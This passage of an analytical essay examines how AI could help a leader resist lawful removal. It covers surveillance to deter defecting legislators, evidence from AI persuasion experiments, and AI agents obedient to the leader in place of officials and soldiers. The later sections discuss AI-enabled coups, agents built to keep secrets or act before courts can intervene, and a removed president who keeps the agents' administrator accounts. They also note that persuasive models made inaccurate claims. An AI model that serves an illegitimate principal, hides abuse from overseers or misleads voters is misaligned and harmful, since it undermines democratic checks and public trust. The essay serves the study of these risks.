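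Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that people who link to their LinkedIn pages aren't trying hard to hide, so careful sources would be harder to find. The agent appeared to identify nine of 33 scientists from partly redacted interviews. But a government would also have call records, building passes and document logs, which the agent lacked.

Surveillance software can deter leaks even if it works poorly, because an official who believes it works may never call a reporter. A government that had automated its offices would also employ fewer potential sources.

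Identifying a source does not always silence them, though. In October 1972, President Richard Nixon's chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman, told Nixon that Mark Felt, the FBI's second most senior official, was leaking information about Watergate. Haldeman was right, but he warned Nixon not to move openly against Felt, who knew almost everything the FBI knew and might reveal it. Felt kept meeting the reporter Bob Woodward in an underground car park.

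### Blackmail and selective prosecution

Surveillance also yields material for blackmail. According to Anthropic, the Chinese religious affairs office had Claude fill in templates on its targets, with a section for scandals and other exploitable leverage. Another operation, which Anthropic linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates, used AI to profile 18 members of the European Parliament and prominent journalists. Anthropic could not confirm that the files reached their intended recipients, and it reports no attempt to blackmail the legislators.

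A leader may be able to threaten legislators with prosecution without knowing anything embarrassing about them. *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (Rozenshtein, 2025) describes "perfect enforcement", in which AI detects every breach of every law. Until now, American officials have had to choose which cases to pursue because they lacked the staff to pursue them all. Rozenshtein worries about a president who punishes every breach, but a president facing removal would gain more by punishing selectively. If investigators had complete records of legislators' taxes, donations and travel, they could probably find something against most of them, and then drop the cases against those who stayed loyal. To outsiders, this could look like ordinary law enforcement.

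Rozenshtein's argument is about what a president could do, but some of the tools are already in use. He reports that systems from the technology company Palantir combine databases from dozens of agencies in real time, and that 20 people using the Pentagon's AI video-analysis programme can do work that once took 2,000.

Blackmail is riskier for the leader than deterrence because each person threatened becomes a witness. A judge who receives a threat can publish it, and a legislator with little to hide has good reason to do the same.

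### How deterring one legislator can stop twelve

A leader who knows which legislators would start a revolt can break it up without having damaging secrets about them. Suppose the opposition holds 55 of a legislature's 100 seats and removal needs 67 votes. Twelve of the 45 members of the leader's party must then defect. Twelve do want the leader gone, but most fear defecting almost alone, so each will wait until a certain number of colleagues have defected. The sociologist Mark Granovetter called this number a threshold in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978).

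Three of the twelve would defect without waiting for anybody. Four would defect once three others had, and the remaining five once seven others had.

| Step | Who defects | Defectors so far | Votes for removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Nobody | 0 | 55 |
| 1 | The three who wait for nobody | 3 | 58 |
| 2 | The four who wait for three others | 7 | 62 |
| 3 | The five who wait for seven others | 12 | 67 |

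Suppose surveillance identifies one of the three members who would defect first, and the leader keeps that member loyal with a threat. Only two defect. The four who were waiting for three colleagues to defect stay loyal, so the last five do too. Removal gets 57 votes and fails, although the leader threatened only one person. If the leader deters all three of the first group, nobody defects and the party looks united.

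In general, if *n* members have defected so far, the next total is the number of willing members whose threshold is *n* or less. The revolt ends when the total stops changing. In this example, the total stops at 12 defectors without surveillance and at 2 when the leader deters one of the first three.

If there are exactly twelve possible defectors, the leader can survive by deterring any one of them. When there are more, the early defectors matter more than the later ones. If thirteen members, rather than five, would join once seven had moved, 20 would defect in all. To survive, the leader would then have to deter either nine of those thirteen or any one of the first seven.

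The model treats thresholds as fixed, but a new recording or a terrible poll can lower many of them at once. It counts all defectors equally, although a former party leader might bring along ten colleagues and an unknown backbencher none. It also assumes that members move one after another in public. Twelve members who trusted each other could agree to defect together, and a secret ballot would let members vote without anyone going first. Finally, the leader has to know who the early movers are, because threatening the wrong person could turn a loyal member into a rebel.

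### Face recognition and protest in China

Protests can make legislators more willing to vote for removal, so a leader has reason to prevent protests too. It is hard to measure whether AI helps prevent them, because police buy more surveillance equipment where they expect unrest. Simply comparing places with and without face recognition could therefore make it look as if the technology caused protests.

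*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) used the weather to get around this problem. The researchers used news reports to identify 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020, and searched almost three million government contracts for purchases of face-recognition AI. Local police bought more of it in the quarter after unrest. The researchers then worked out which weather conditions made unrest more likely, and tested whether those conditions had less effect where police had already bought a lot of AI.

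A one-standard-deviation increase in the police's accumulated AI purchases cut the effect of the weather by about a quarter. When police had bought both AI and high-resolution cameras, a similar increase cut it by about half, while cameras alone made no clear difference. Face-recognition AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no detectable effect either, which makes it less likely that the result just reflects richer or better-run local governments. The one-quarter estimate is not very precise, and in the simplest version of the analysis it is significant only at the 10 per cent level.

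A year after buying AI surveillance technology, police departments were hiring fewer officers, and more of those they hired worked at desks. This is an early sign of a government needing fewer officers on the street to keep control.

Beraja and colleagues do not attribute China's political stability mainly to AI. Their method picks up protests that depend on the weather, which may involve less committed people than the protests that threaten a government. No crowd in China could have persuaded a legislature to remove the country's leader. The study is good evidence that face recognition can reduce local unrest, but only indirect evidence about removal in a democracy.

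Chinese surveillance AI is spreading to other countries. Beraja, Kao and colleagues found that autocracies and weak democracies are especially likely to import it in years of unrest. These imports coincide with a decline in the quality of the countries' institutions, though the decline may have begun for other reasons.

### Spyware and wiretaps in democracies

*From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) notes that surveillance is also expanding outside historically authoritarian states. Democratic governments have repeatedly spied on politicians, judges and reporters, but the best-documented cases involve older tools. Spyware such as Pegasus, Predator and Graphite secretly takes over a phone and lets its operator read encrypted messages, whereas a wiretap only intercepts calls.

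| Place and period | Who was watched | Method | Known use of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colombia, 2000s | Supreme Court judges, journalists, opposition politicians | Wiretaps and informants | None |
| Macedonia, until 2015 | Ministers, judges, journalists, opposition politicians | Wiretaps | None |
| Spain, mainly 2017–2020 | At least 65 people linked to Catalan politics, including legislators | Mostly Pegasus | None |
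| Poland, 2019 | The head of the opposition's election campaign | Pegasus | None |
| Greece, 2020–2021 | An opposition politician and a financial reporter | Predator and wiretaps | None |
| Italy, 2024–2025 | Journalists and migrant-rights activists | Graphite | None |
| European Parliament, reported 2026 | 18 members, as well as journalists | Research into their lives and work | Claude helped to profile them |

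Not all of these cases prove that the government in power spied illegally. Spain's intelligence service had court approval for 18 of its targets. Italy's government admitted watching activists, but a parliamentary committee found no evidence that it had targeted the newspaper editor who first complained. Greece's intelligence service acknowledged tapping the politician's phone, but a Supreme Court prosecutor found no link between state agencies and Predator.

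The Polish case comes closest to a leader's allies using surveillance to protect their hold on power. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, found that someone had hacked Krzysztof Brejza's phone 33 times in 2019, while he was running the opposition's parliamentary campaign. State television broadcast doctored versions of his stolen text messages. The governing party, Law and Justice, won the election, though nobody can tell how much the hacking affected the result. The party's leader later confirmed that Poland had bought the spyware Pegasus but denied using it against the opposition. The party lost power in 2023.

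Colombia's DAS intelligence agency spied on the Supreme Court while the court was investigating allies of President Álvaro Uribe for ties to paramilitary groups. The judges continued their investigation and convicted dozens of politicians. A court later sent a former head of the DAS to prison.

AI would change such operations mainly after the break-in. A politician's phone can hold years of messages, and someone has to read them to find the useful ones. A language model could do that overnight for every phone in a legislature. It could also help find people, as Yoon's counterintelligence command was trying to do on the night of martial law. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) reports tests of how well models can find people from fragments of information. On some of the military and intelligence tasks it covers,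 models could do what only a few highly trained experts could before.

### When surveillance misleads the leader

The more a leader frightens people, the less surveillance reveals about their loyalty, because people who expect punishment for disloyalty pretend to be loyal. The economist Timur Kuran calls this preference falsification in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995). The two Sri Lankan ministers who raised their hands for President Premadasa while backing the attempt to remove him would have been classified as loyal by software trained on such behaviour.

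AI could reduce this problem by using evidence that is harder to fake, such as where people go and whom they call late at night. But people who know what the system measures can leave their phones at home and talk in person, although Mali's platform is meant to detect some secret meetings. Legislators have an advantage over most plotters because they work in the same building and have ordinary reasons to talk, so a conversation between two of them does not prove that they are plotting.

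The people who run the system can also mislead the leader. An intelligence chief may exaggerate threats to get a larger budget or hide bad news to keep the job. An AI system's reports might be less distorted, but only if the officials who choose its data and targets allow it.

### When surveillance becomes the scandal

Surveillance can also lead to the offence that forces a leader from office. On 17 June 1972, police arrested five men with bugging equipment in the Democratic Party's offices in the Watergate complex in Washington. Nixon's attempt to cover up his campaign's involvement led to the first article of impeachment that the House Judiciary Committee approved in 1974. The second accused him of abusing power, partly by having the FBI and other agencies conduct unlawful electronic surveillance. The decisive evidence came from a recording system that Nixon had installed in his office.

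In Macedonia, the opposition leader Zoran Zaev began releasing phone calls that the government had secretly recorded in February 2015, and said it had spied on about 20,000 people. In some of the recordings, ministers discussed electoral fraud. Prime Minister Nikola Gruevski blamed foreign spies, but protests followed, and he resigned in January 2016 under an agreement that the European Union had brokered.

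A surveillance scandal doesn't always lead to a leader's removal. In Greece, the head of the intelligence service and the prime minister's chief aide resigned in August 2022. The following January, Prime Minister Kyriakos Mitsotakis kept his majority and survived a confidence vote over the affair by 156 votes to 143. He won re-election that summer, when many voters cared more about the economy.

A leader who spied with AI would need fewer burglars and technicians who might talk. The system would still produce search records, transcripts and dossiers that could leak, and a complete archive of the spying would badly damage the leader if it got out.

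### Protest in heavily watched states

East Germany is the best-known case of surveillance failing to save a regime. In 1989, its security service, the Stasi, had about 90,000 employees and well over 150,000 informants in a country of 16 million. The Stasi knew the organised opposition well, and in a report that June it listed about 160 groups with roughly 2,500 active members. But most of the roughly 70,000 people who marched in Leipzig on 9 October had never belonged to any of those groups, and the police did not stop them.

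A ranking of citizens by past dissent would probably have missed most of that crowd. In the threshold model's terms, the Stasi had identified the people who would protest first, but events that year had lowered everyone else's thresholds too.

In November 2022, after a fire killed at least ten people in the locked-down city of Ürümqi, crowds in many Chinese cities protested against the government's Covid restrictions despite camera surveillance. The government dropped most of the restrictions within two weeks, though the spread of the virus and a weak economy had also made them hard to maintain. Police used phone data to trace protesters. Some protesters had demanded Xi Jinping's resignation, but he stayed in power.

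Eight days after the Leipzig march, the ruling Politburo voted out East Germany's leader, Erich Honecker. Its members included Erich Mielke, the head of the Stasi, who by participants' accounts told the meeting that he had compromising information about Honecker. The surveillance system had worked well enough to collect damaging material on the leader, but the man who controlled it had turned against him.

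## AI persuasion and a leader's public support

While a leader would aim surveillance at the few people who could start or decide a removal, AI persuasion could reach the voters those people listen to. Most presidents who lost office through impeachment were already unpopular, so a leader who could use AI to stay popular might never face a serious vote on removal.

### A White House answer to a scandal

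Rozenshtein imagines how an American president might try this in 2027, when Congress is investigating a major scandal and courts have ruled against the president. A White House AI system sends people messages that fit their concerns. A parent in Ohio who worries about safety reads invented local crime statistics and a claim that the investigation threatens police funding. A law student next door, who cares about civil liberties, reads that the investigation is a partisan witch hunt. The system tests different versions and adjusts them as it learns who is open to persuasion. The White House also persuades social media companies to treat news of the hearings as disinformation and show it to fewer people. It publishes so much itself that critics are hard to hear.

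Rozenshtein argues that the First Amendment would not prevent this, because the Supreme Court has held that it does not restrict the government's own speech. The doctrine lets a government choose which monuments to put in a park, for example. Rozenshtein finds no limit in the case law on how many messages a government may send or how precisely it may target them.

The argument is stronger for the messages than for the pressure on platforms. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that officials may try to persuade companies but may not coerce them into punishing or suppressing speech. However, a company that depends on federal contracts might comply without an explicit threat. Congress also routinely bars agencies from spending public money on unauthorised "publicity or propaganda". In 2005 the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor,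 found that the Education Department had broken this ban by secretly paying a commentator to promote its policies. But an audit completed months later would come too late to affect a removal vote, and a president's campaign organisation could pay for the messages instead.

### What the experiments found

In most experiments on AI persuasion, participants rate a policy or a candidate, chat with a model instructed to change their minds, and then give a second rating. Researchers compare these participants with people who had a different chat, often about something unrelated to politics.

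*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025; later published in *Science*) tested 19 models on 707 British political issues. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025, *Nature*) had models argue for candidates in the 2024 American election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models with debating champions and professional canvassers. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) gave people a chatbot for everyday use and had it argue covertly about a universal basic income.

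| Experiment | People | Immediate effect | Later effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| British policy issues, one chat | 76,977 | 9 to 12 points for the leading models | 36–42% left after a month, for one model |
| US presidential candidates, one chat | Over 2,300 | 3.9 points towards Harris, 1.5 towards Trump, among the other side's voters | About a third left after a month |
| Canadian and Polish candidates, one chat | 1,530 and 2,118 | About 10 points among the other side's voters | — |
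| Models against human experts, one chat | 4,055, of whom 2,782 answered a later survey | 12.9 points | 1.9 points after 5 to 10 months |
| Basic income, eight weeks of covert argument | 3,160, including the next row | 1 point | — |
| Basic income, one open chat | See above | 21 points | — |

The first four rows show movement on a scale from 0 to 100. The last two show the change in the percentage of people on the side the chatbot argued for.

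The American result is the most relevant to removal because it concerns presidential candidates whom voters already knew well. It is also much smaller than the other results for a single open chat. The figures in the table come from Waldron (2026), in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*. One of the researchers gave Science in Poland a higher figure for the pro-Trump model, 2.3 points. Either figure would be large for a political advertisement, since advertising usually changes vote choice by less than one percentage point, according to Vargiu and Nai (2025) in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*.

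Whether the American effect lasted is less certain. Lin and colleagues calculated the figure of about a third from how much of each person's initial change remained. When they instead compared everyone who had talked to the pro-Harris model with everyone who had talked to the pro-Trump one, the remaining difference in candidate preference was too small to distinguish from chance.

The models were more persuasive than the human experts. They beat the 56 debaters, who included four world champions, by 4.6 points, even though the debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for bonuses of up to £1,000. The models beat the canvassers by 5.9 points. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments did better than the models' average.

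### Why the models persuade

The models' advantage seems to come from how much information they produce. A model replied almost instantly with about 294 words, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited a model to a debater's speed and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than debaters who had practised against the AI. In Canada, a model arguing for the Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre, raised his share of intended votes by 7.2 points, but by only 2.5 when it was told to avoid facts and evidence.

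Claims don't have to be true to persuade. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues rated 81 per cent of the models' claims as accurate, but in the most persuasive set-ups about 30 per cent were inaccurate. In the later contest with experts, false claims were associated with about as much persuasion as true ones, and participants mostly couldn't tell when their partner was making things up. So invented crime statistics like those in Rozenshtein's scenario might persuade people, at least until someone with a large audience corrected them. But when the researchers told one model to fabricate information, it did not become more persuasive. The falsehoods seem to be more a by-product of making many claims than a persuasive technique in themselves.

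Other parts of Rozenshtein's scenario look weaker. It relies on personalised messages, but giving the models information about each person added less than half a point on average. In the scenario people also read messages, but chats with the same models were 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message. A president would probably do better with a chatbot that answered people's questions about the scandal at length.

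### Messages people can ignore

In these experiments, researchers paid people to talk with the AI. Nature Asia adds that participants in the election experiments knew the AI would try to persuade them, so the effects may differ in real politics. Outside the experiments, voters can delete unwanted political messages or switch chatbots if they dislike one's politics.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tried to measure persuasion in more ordinary use. Participants spent four weeks getting used to a chatbot. For the next eight weeks, some of them used a version that argued against their view of a basic income whenever the subject fitted the conversation. The researchers chose basic income because few people have firm views on it and it is easy to bring up when talking about work or money.

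Even so, after five weeks only a third of these people had come across the subject of basic income. The researchers then added an economic news story and suggested topics to the chatbot's home page, but 40 per cent still never encountered it. Those who did changed their views only slightly, perhaps because the chatbot's remarks were short: it typically wrote 54 words about basic income in such a conversation, compared with 212 in the open chat. People in the covert group also rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

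A scandal would give a chatbot more chances to persuade people, because they would ask about it themselves. But most people don't use chatbots much for politics. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that elections or voting came up in about 0.5 per cent of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026, a few weeks before the midterms. The people who do ask chatbots about politics tend to follow it closely, and they are usually the hardest to persuade.

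### How much of a collapse could AI offset?

The effect of AI persuasion on a president's public support can be roughly estimated by multiplying the effect on a voter who has a persuasive chat, the share of voters who have one, and the share of the effect that lasts until legislators decide. The estimate here uses the 12.9-point effect from the contest with human experts. Nobody knows how many voters a president could get to chat about a scandal for about ten minutes. The table assumes 20 per cent, which is probably too high. About 40 per cent of the effect remains after a month and 15 per cent after five to ten months.

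| Assumptions | Effect on each voter reached | Share reached | Share that lasts | Gain in support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision after a month | 12.9 points | 20% | 40% | 1.0 point |
| Decision after five to ten months | 12.9 points | 20% | 15% | 0.4 points |
| Decision after a month, every voter reached | 12.9 points | 100% | 40% | 5.2 points |
| Every voter reached, larger effect, no fading | 21 points | 100% | 100% | 21 points |

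Two presidents removed by impeachment had lost far more support than that, 29 percentage points each. Gallup Korea put Park Geun-hye's approval at 33 per cent in September 2016 and 4 per cent in late November, shortly before the National Assembly impeached her. In Brazil, the share of people who rated Dilma Rousseff's government good or excellent in Datafolha's polls fell from 42 per cent in December 2014 to 13 per cent in March 2015. It was 13 per cent again in April 2016, when the Chamber of Deputies impeached her.

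Under the first row's assumptions, AI would have restored about one point of Park's lost support. Rousseff's ratings stayed low for more than a year, so the second row fits her case better, though its estimate may still be too high. The last row uses the 21-point effect from the open chat about basic income and assumes an impossibly wide reach and no fading, but the result is still below 29 points.

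The calculation mixes two kinds of measurement. Approval is the share of people on each side, while 12.9 points is an average shift along a scale. The open chat about basic income moved people about 12 points on a comparable scale but changed the yes-or-no result by 21, so the gains in the first three rows might need to be nearly doubled. But opinions about a president in a scandal are probably firmer than opinions about basic income. Several chats might have more effect than one, but Hackenburg and colleagues leave that question open.

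A president also doesn't need to recover all the lost support to survive. Park would have survived if 35 of the 234 legislators who voted to impeach her had refused. A gain of one or two points in public support would hardly have swayed that many legislators, but it might matter where removal depended on one or two votes.

### Mobilising loyal supporters

A leader trying to avoid removal may gain more from using AI to persuade their own party's voters than from using it to raise national approval. Legislators from the leader's party often worry more about those voters, who can end their careers by choosing another candidate. If the party's voters stay loyal to the leader and tell their legislators so, those legislators can keep blocking removal even as the rest of the country turns against the leader.

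AI seems good at getting people to act on views they already hold. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had models urge 14,779 British adults to take actions such as signing real petitions. In the second of two experiments, people who chatted with a model about signing were 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign than people who chatted about something else. The chats increased signing mainly among people who already supported the cause, but changed opinions mainly among those who did not.

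Of the persuasion methods, filling the conversation with information about the issue changed opinions the most but produced the fewest signatures. Helping people plan when and how to act produced more signatures, and a mixture of all the methods raised signing by 23.7 points.

This suggests that a leader facing removal might use AI to get supporters to phone their senators or attend a rally. But signing a petition takes only a minute, and the experiments did not test anything as demanding as attending a rally. Legislators might also give the calls less weight if they knew AI had prompted them.

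### AI in recent elections

AI's effect on elections has so far been hard to see. *AI and Democracy* (George and Klaus, 2026) reports that AI did not cause the widespread damage that was feared in the many elections of 2024. Its most serious case is Romania, where a Russian operation reportedly used AI and other digital tools to influence the first round of the 2024 presidential election. A court annulled the result, but the annulment doesn't show how many votes the operation changed or how much of its effect came from AI.

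Campaigns in the American midterms of November 2026 spent over 3,000 times as much promoting AI-generated ads as in 2024, according to Nieman Lab's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads* (2026). Some of the ads used AI in place of stock footage, while others were deepfakes, including an invented monologue by a Senate candidate in Texas. Republican-affiliated groups accounted for about 90 per cent of the spending, but the Republicans lost both houses of Congress.

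This result doesn't show that the ads failed, because nobody can observe how the Republicans would have done without them. The president's party has lost House seats in nearly every midterm since the Second World War, and voters were also concerned about the war with Iran and the cost of electricity. Campaigns also tend to spend most on advertising where they expect a close race. To isolate the effect of the AI ads, researchers would need something like an experiment that randomly assigned voters to see AI ads, ordinary ads or no ads.

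The midterms are also a poor test of how well chatbots persuade, because AI-made ads can't answer a voter's objections. But the president's party lost badly despite heavily outspending its opponents on such ads, which is evidence against the strongest version of the fear, that AI persuasion can guarantee a leader public support.

### When the opposition has AI too

During a scandal, both the president and the accusers can use AI. If their chatbots are equally persuasive and reach the same number of people, the effects should roughly cancel out. On the same assumptions as before, if the president's chatbots reach 40 per cent of voters and the opposition's reach 20 per cent, the president's net gain after a month is about one point.

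Access to the best models would give the president only a limited advantage in persuasion. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that training a model with ten times as much computing power made it about 1.6 points more persuasive. When they used a second model to pick a small open model's most persuasive replies, the small model's effect rose from about 6 points to 9, matching a version of GPT-4o released in August 2024. An opposition party could afford to do the same. Secret training methods might give a president a larger advantage, since two versions of GPT-4o of similar size differed by 3.5 points. Private data about voters would add little if personalisation remains as weak as it was in these experiments.

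Control of platforms is more worrying because AI persuasion is limited mainly by its reach. A president with power over the companies that run chatbots and social media could reach more people and make it harder for the opposition to reach anyone. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that companies that supply the models could also tilt a contest by deciding which positions their models will argue for. A president might be able to pressure them to do this.

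Crude attempts are easy to notice. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects, and users and journalists quickly noticed. Leaving information out would be harder to detect. Vladimiro Montesinos bribed Peru's television channels partly to ignore the opposition, and a chatbot could similarly give bland answers about a scandal or decline to discuss it. Keeping news from people might help a leader more than persuading them, but the experiments provide little evidence about this because they measured the effect of hearing an argument.

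### Flooding and doubt

Messages can also help a leader without improving anyone's opinion of the leader. If they make news of a scandal hard to find, or leave people unsure whether the evidence is real, people may not turn against the leader.

China's government used people to flood social media with posts before language models were available. In *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction, Not Engaged Argument* (2017), King, Pan and Roberts estimated that it produced about 448 million posts a year. The posts mostly changed the subject, often by praising the country, rather than arguing with critics. AI would make such posts much cheaper to produce, but the tactic would probably work less well where independent broadcasters can put a scandal in front of a national audience.

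A leader can keep public support even after everyone has heard about a scandal, if people doubt the reports. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron call the benefit a liar gets from other people's fakes the "liar's dividend". Schiff, Schiff and Bueno tested it in *The Liar's Dividend* (2025), with five experiments on more than 15,000 American adults. Participants read or watched reports of real scandals and then saw the politician respond. Falsely calling a written report misinformation won the politician more support than apologising or staying silent, but the same claim mostly failed when the report was on video.

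Those experiments took place before AI video became convincing, so real video may now be less effective against false denials. George and Klaus surveyed Californians in the summer of 2025 and found that only 8 per cent were very confident they could tell real content from fake online. That September, Donald Trump dismissed a video of objects falling from a White House window as probably made with AI, although the White House had already told reporters that it showed maintenance work.

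But the people who decide a removal can check whether a video is real by calling witnesses, examining the original device and comparing the recording with other records. In October 2016, the South Korean broadcaster JTBC reported that it had found a tablet computer containing drafts of Park's speeches, which linked her to Choi Soon-sil. Park's defenders said for years that someone had tampered with the tablet. Yet Park had admitted the day after the report that Choi had helped with her speeches, and prosecutors soon had testimony and phone recordings as well. Her approval fell from 25 per cent to 5 per cent in two weeks.

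## Replacing officials and soldiers with AI that obeys the leader

While surveillance and persuasion aim to change what people do, an automated bureaucracy would reduce the number of people a leader needs. Automation would most directly affect compliance, because a removed leader can stay in power only while someone or something keeps carrying out the leader's orders.

### How a loyal AI workforce could protect a leader

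Gene Sharp argued that rulers depend on other people's cooperation. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that this dependence would end if AI could do all of those people's work and were loyal only to the leader. A strike would achieve little, because AI could do the strikers' jobs. The leader could later replace even the allies who had helped in taking power.

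Davidson and his co-authors don't expect AI to be loyal to leaders by default, since government and military systems would face pressure to follow the law. But in a scenario they describe, an army rushes to buy robots to replace soldiers during a crisis with a rival power. The head of state, as commander-in-chief, insists that the robots follow presidential orders. The developers train them to obey both the law and the head of state, and nobody settles which comes first. In a disputed removal, the two would conflict, because the old president might keep giving orders after losing the right to do so.

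The leader wouldn't have to automate the whole army, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces stayed out. Forethought also worries about civilian bodies that are meant to check the executive, such as electoral commissions. A recall, for example, depends on the officials who verify signatures. The full argument, however, assumes AI that outperforms top human experts and can control robots able to do a soldier's job. Both were far off in April 2025, and AI has since advanced much more at desk work than at soldiering.

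Rozenshtein makes a narrower argument that assumes less capable AI. Presidents have always struggled to control the federal bureaucracy, which now has nearly three million people. Rozenshtein imagines training a model on a president's speeches, orders and social media posts, then using it to review every agency's memos and recommendations. The model would apply the president's likely views to every decision, even ones as minor as a wetlands permit. Officials would keep their jobs but lose much of their freedom to delay or reinterpret orders.

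Rozenshtein's example of an early step is the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a team that Trump set up to cut spending. In 2025 DOGE asked federal employees to describe their week's work and, according to Rozenshtein, used AI to judge whether it was essential. He later said he didn't know how far the effort had got. But similar software could search employees' messages for signs of disloyalty.

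*Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, 2026) describes four ways automation could weaken the checks on a president. Each threatens a condition that removal depends on.

| Effect of automation | Condition at risk | How it could help the leader |
|---|---|---|
| Less resistance to unlawful orders | Compliance | An AI agent has no conscience to trouble it and no prosecution to fear |
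| Fewer whistleblowers | Exposure | Developers will build agents to keep secrets, so officials may give them the most controversial work |
| Action too fast for review | Decision | Agents could finish an unlawful act before a court could stop it |
| Hidden attribution | Exposure | Investigators might be unable to trace an act, such as hacking a rival, to the government |

The loss of whistleblowers could matter long before any vote on removal. O'Keefe and his co-authors list scandals that came to light because soldiers or officials spoke up, including the torture of prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq. But people outside government can expose automated abuses too. The Dutch tax authority used an algorithm to flag families as likely benefit fraudsters, partly because of dual nationality. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) notes that case officers were unable in practice to use their formal power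 to overrule it. Parents, lawyers, journalists and members of parliament exposed the abuse, and the government resigned in January 2021.

The thousands of victims in the Dutch scandal knew that the state was demanding money from them, but a judge whose email an AI agent had secretly read would not know there was anything to report. Automation is therefore most likely to keep abuse from being exposed when the victims are unaware of it, as they often are when a leader spies on the people who might decide whether to remove that leader.

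Speed matters less in an impeachment, which usually takes weeks, than in a crisis. South Korea's legislators had about two and a half hours to vote down martial law in 2024, and a court could hardly have acted sooner.

### What governments have automated so far

The US government's annual inventory of its civilian uses of AI listed 3,611 in 2025, and agencies had deployed or were piloting 1,818 of them, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). Published estimates of the increase since 2024 range from 69 to 105 per cent, apparently because they start from different totals for that year. Part of the rise reflects better reporting. NASA, for example, went from 18 listed uses to 425 without a major change in what it was doing, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*.

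The inventory leaves out much of what matters for removal, including the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and DOGE's projects. *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), from the White House budget office (OMB), also lets agencies report ordinary commercial products in bulk. Those products are already common. An OMB official said that more than three-quarters of the large agencies had given a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees.

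Nearly 60 per cent of the uses with a stage listed in the inventory are still in a pilot or have not reached one, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). Agencies must explain how they test and monitor the riskiest uses, in which AI is the main basis for an important decision, but they left out some of the required information for more than 85 per cent of the deployed uses in this category.

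A few tools already check the government's work against the president's wishes. At the federal agency for children and families, two of them screen grants and job descriptions for conflicts with Trump's executive orders against diversity programmes. The same OMB official suggested using AI to keep the work of government "consistent with presidential direction and presidential intent". The agency's tools are a modest form of what Rozenshtein describes, because they compare documents with published orders rather than with a model of the president's opinions.

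AI can also help choose the people who fill the remaining jobs. According to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026), the federal personnel office has advised that AI used to help evaluate job applicants is probably not subject to the stricter risk rules. That advice does not concern political loyalty, but a leader who could screen applicants for loyalty would have less need to replace people with machines.

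DOGE explicitly linked AI to staff cuts, though there seems to be no public total of the jobs cut for that reason. Sometimes the cuts come first and AI fills the gap. Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*, quotes Rudolf Rojas, an IT security lead at the Agriculture Department, who said at an event that the government no longer has the resources to keep a person overseeing AI tasks. Rojas would give AI agents "minimal privileges" and monitor them continuously. An adviser at the border agency, speaking at the same event, wanted to keep people involved. Staff cuts can thus remove a human check from an agency even if nobody intended to remove it.

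Military automation is harder to measure. *'Digital employees' are coming to the Defense Logistics Agency* (Konkel, 2026) reports that the agency, which supplies the armed forces, has nearly 200 AI agents running autonomously. *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026) reports that the Army's cyber command has "mapped out" a whole network-defence team made up of agents, but this is still a plan. Defence secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in October, and *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon is now trying to settle the details.

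The Pentagon is also testing AI to manage classified information, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026). The software might release old secrets faster, or it might keep embarrassing documents secret with fewer people ever reading them. Outsiders may struggle to tell which it is doing. After Trump had the Pentagon's main AI office renamed, experts urged it to publish as much as its predecessor had, according to Vincent's *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (2026).

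None of this amounts to an automated security force. Both armies in Ukraine have used drones that steer themselves to a target a pilot has chosen, but these drones can't arrest a legislator or hold a building for a week. People still have to do that work, and they also arm, charge and repair the drones. Rozenshtein expects courts to keep requiring a human lawyer to speak for the government. So a president who wanted to defy removal today would still need many people to cooperate, though perhaps fewer clerks and analysts than before.

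### A removed president who still controls the AI agents

Suppose AI agents do much of a government's routine work, and the president's office holds the administrator accounts. Whoever controls these accounts can change the agents' instructions, decide whose orders they accept and lock other users out. The legislature lawfully removes the president, who declares the vote void and keeps using the accounts. The successor is legally entitled to use them but can't log in because only the president's office has the passwords.

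No government has faced this situation, so the times in the table are rough guesses. They assume a country like the United States, with independent companies and many separate police forces. They also assume that AI agents obey whoever is logged in, which real models might not do.

| Function | What the old president could do | Who could cut the president off | How quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments | Stop the salaries of judges and legislators, or pay loyal guards | The central bank and other banks that move the money | Hours |
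| Communications | Lock the successor out of government email and tell every official that the vote was void | Companies that run the networks and servers | Minutes to hours |
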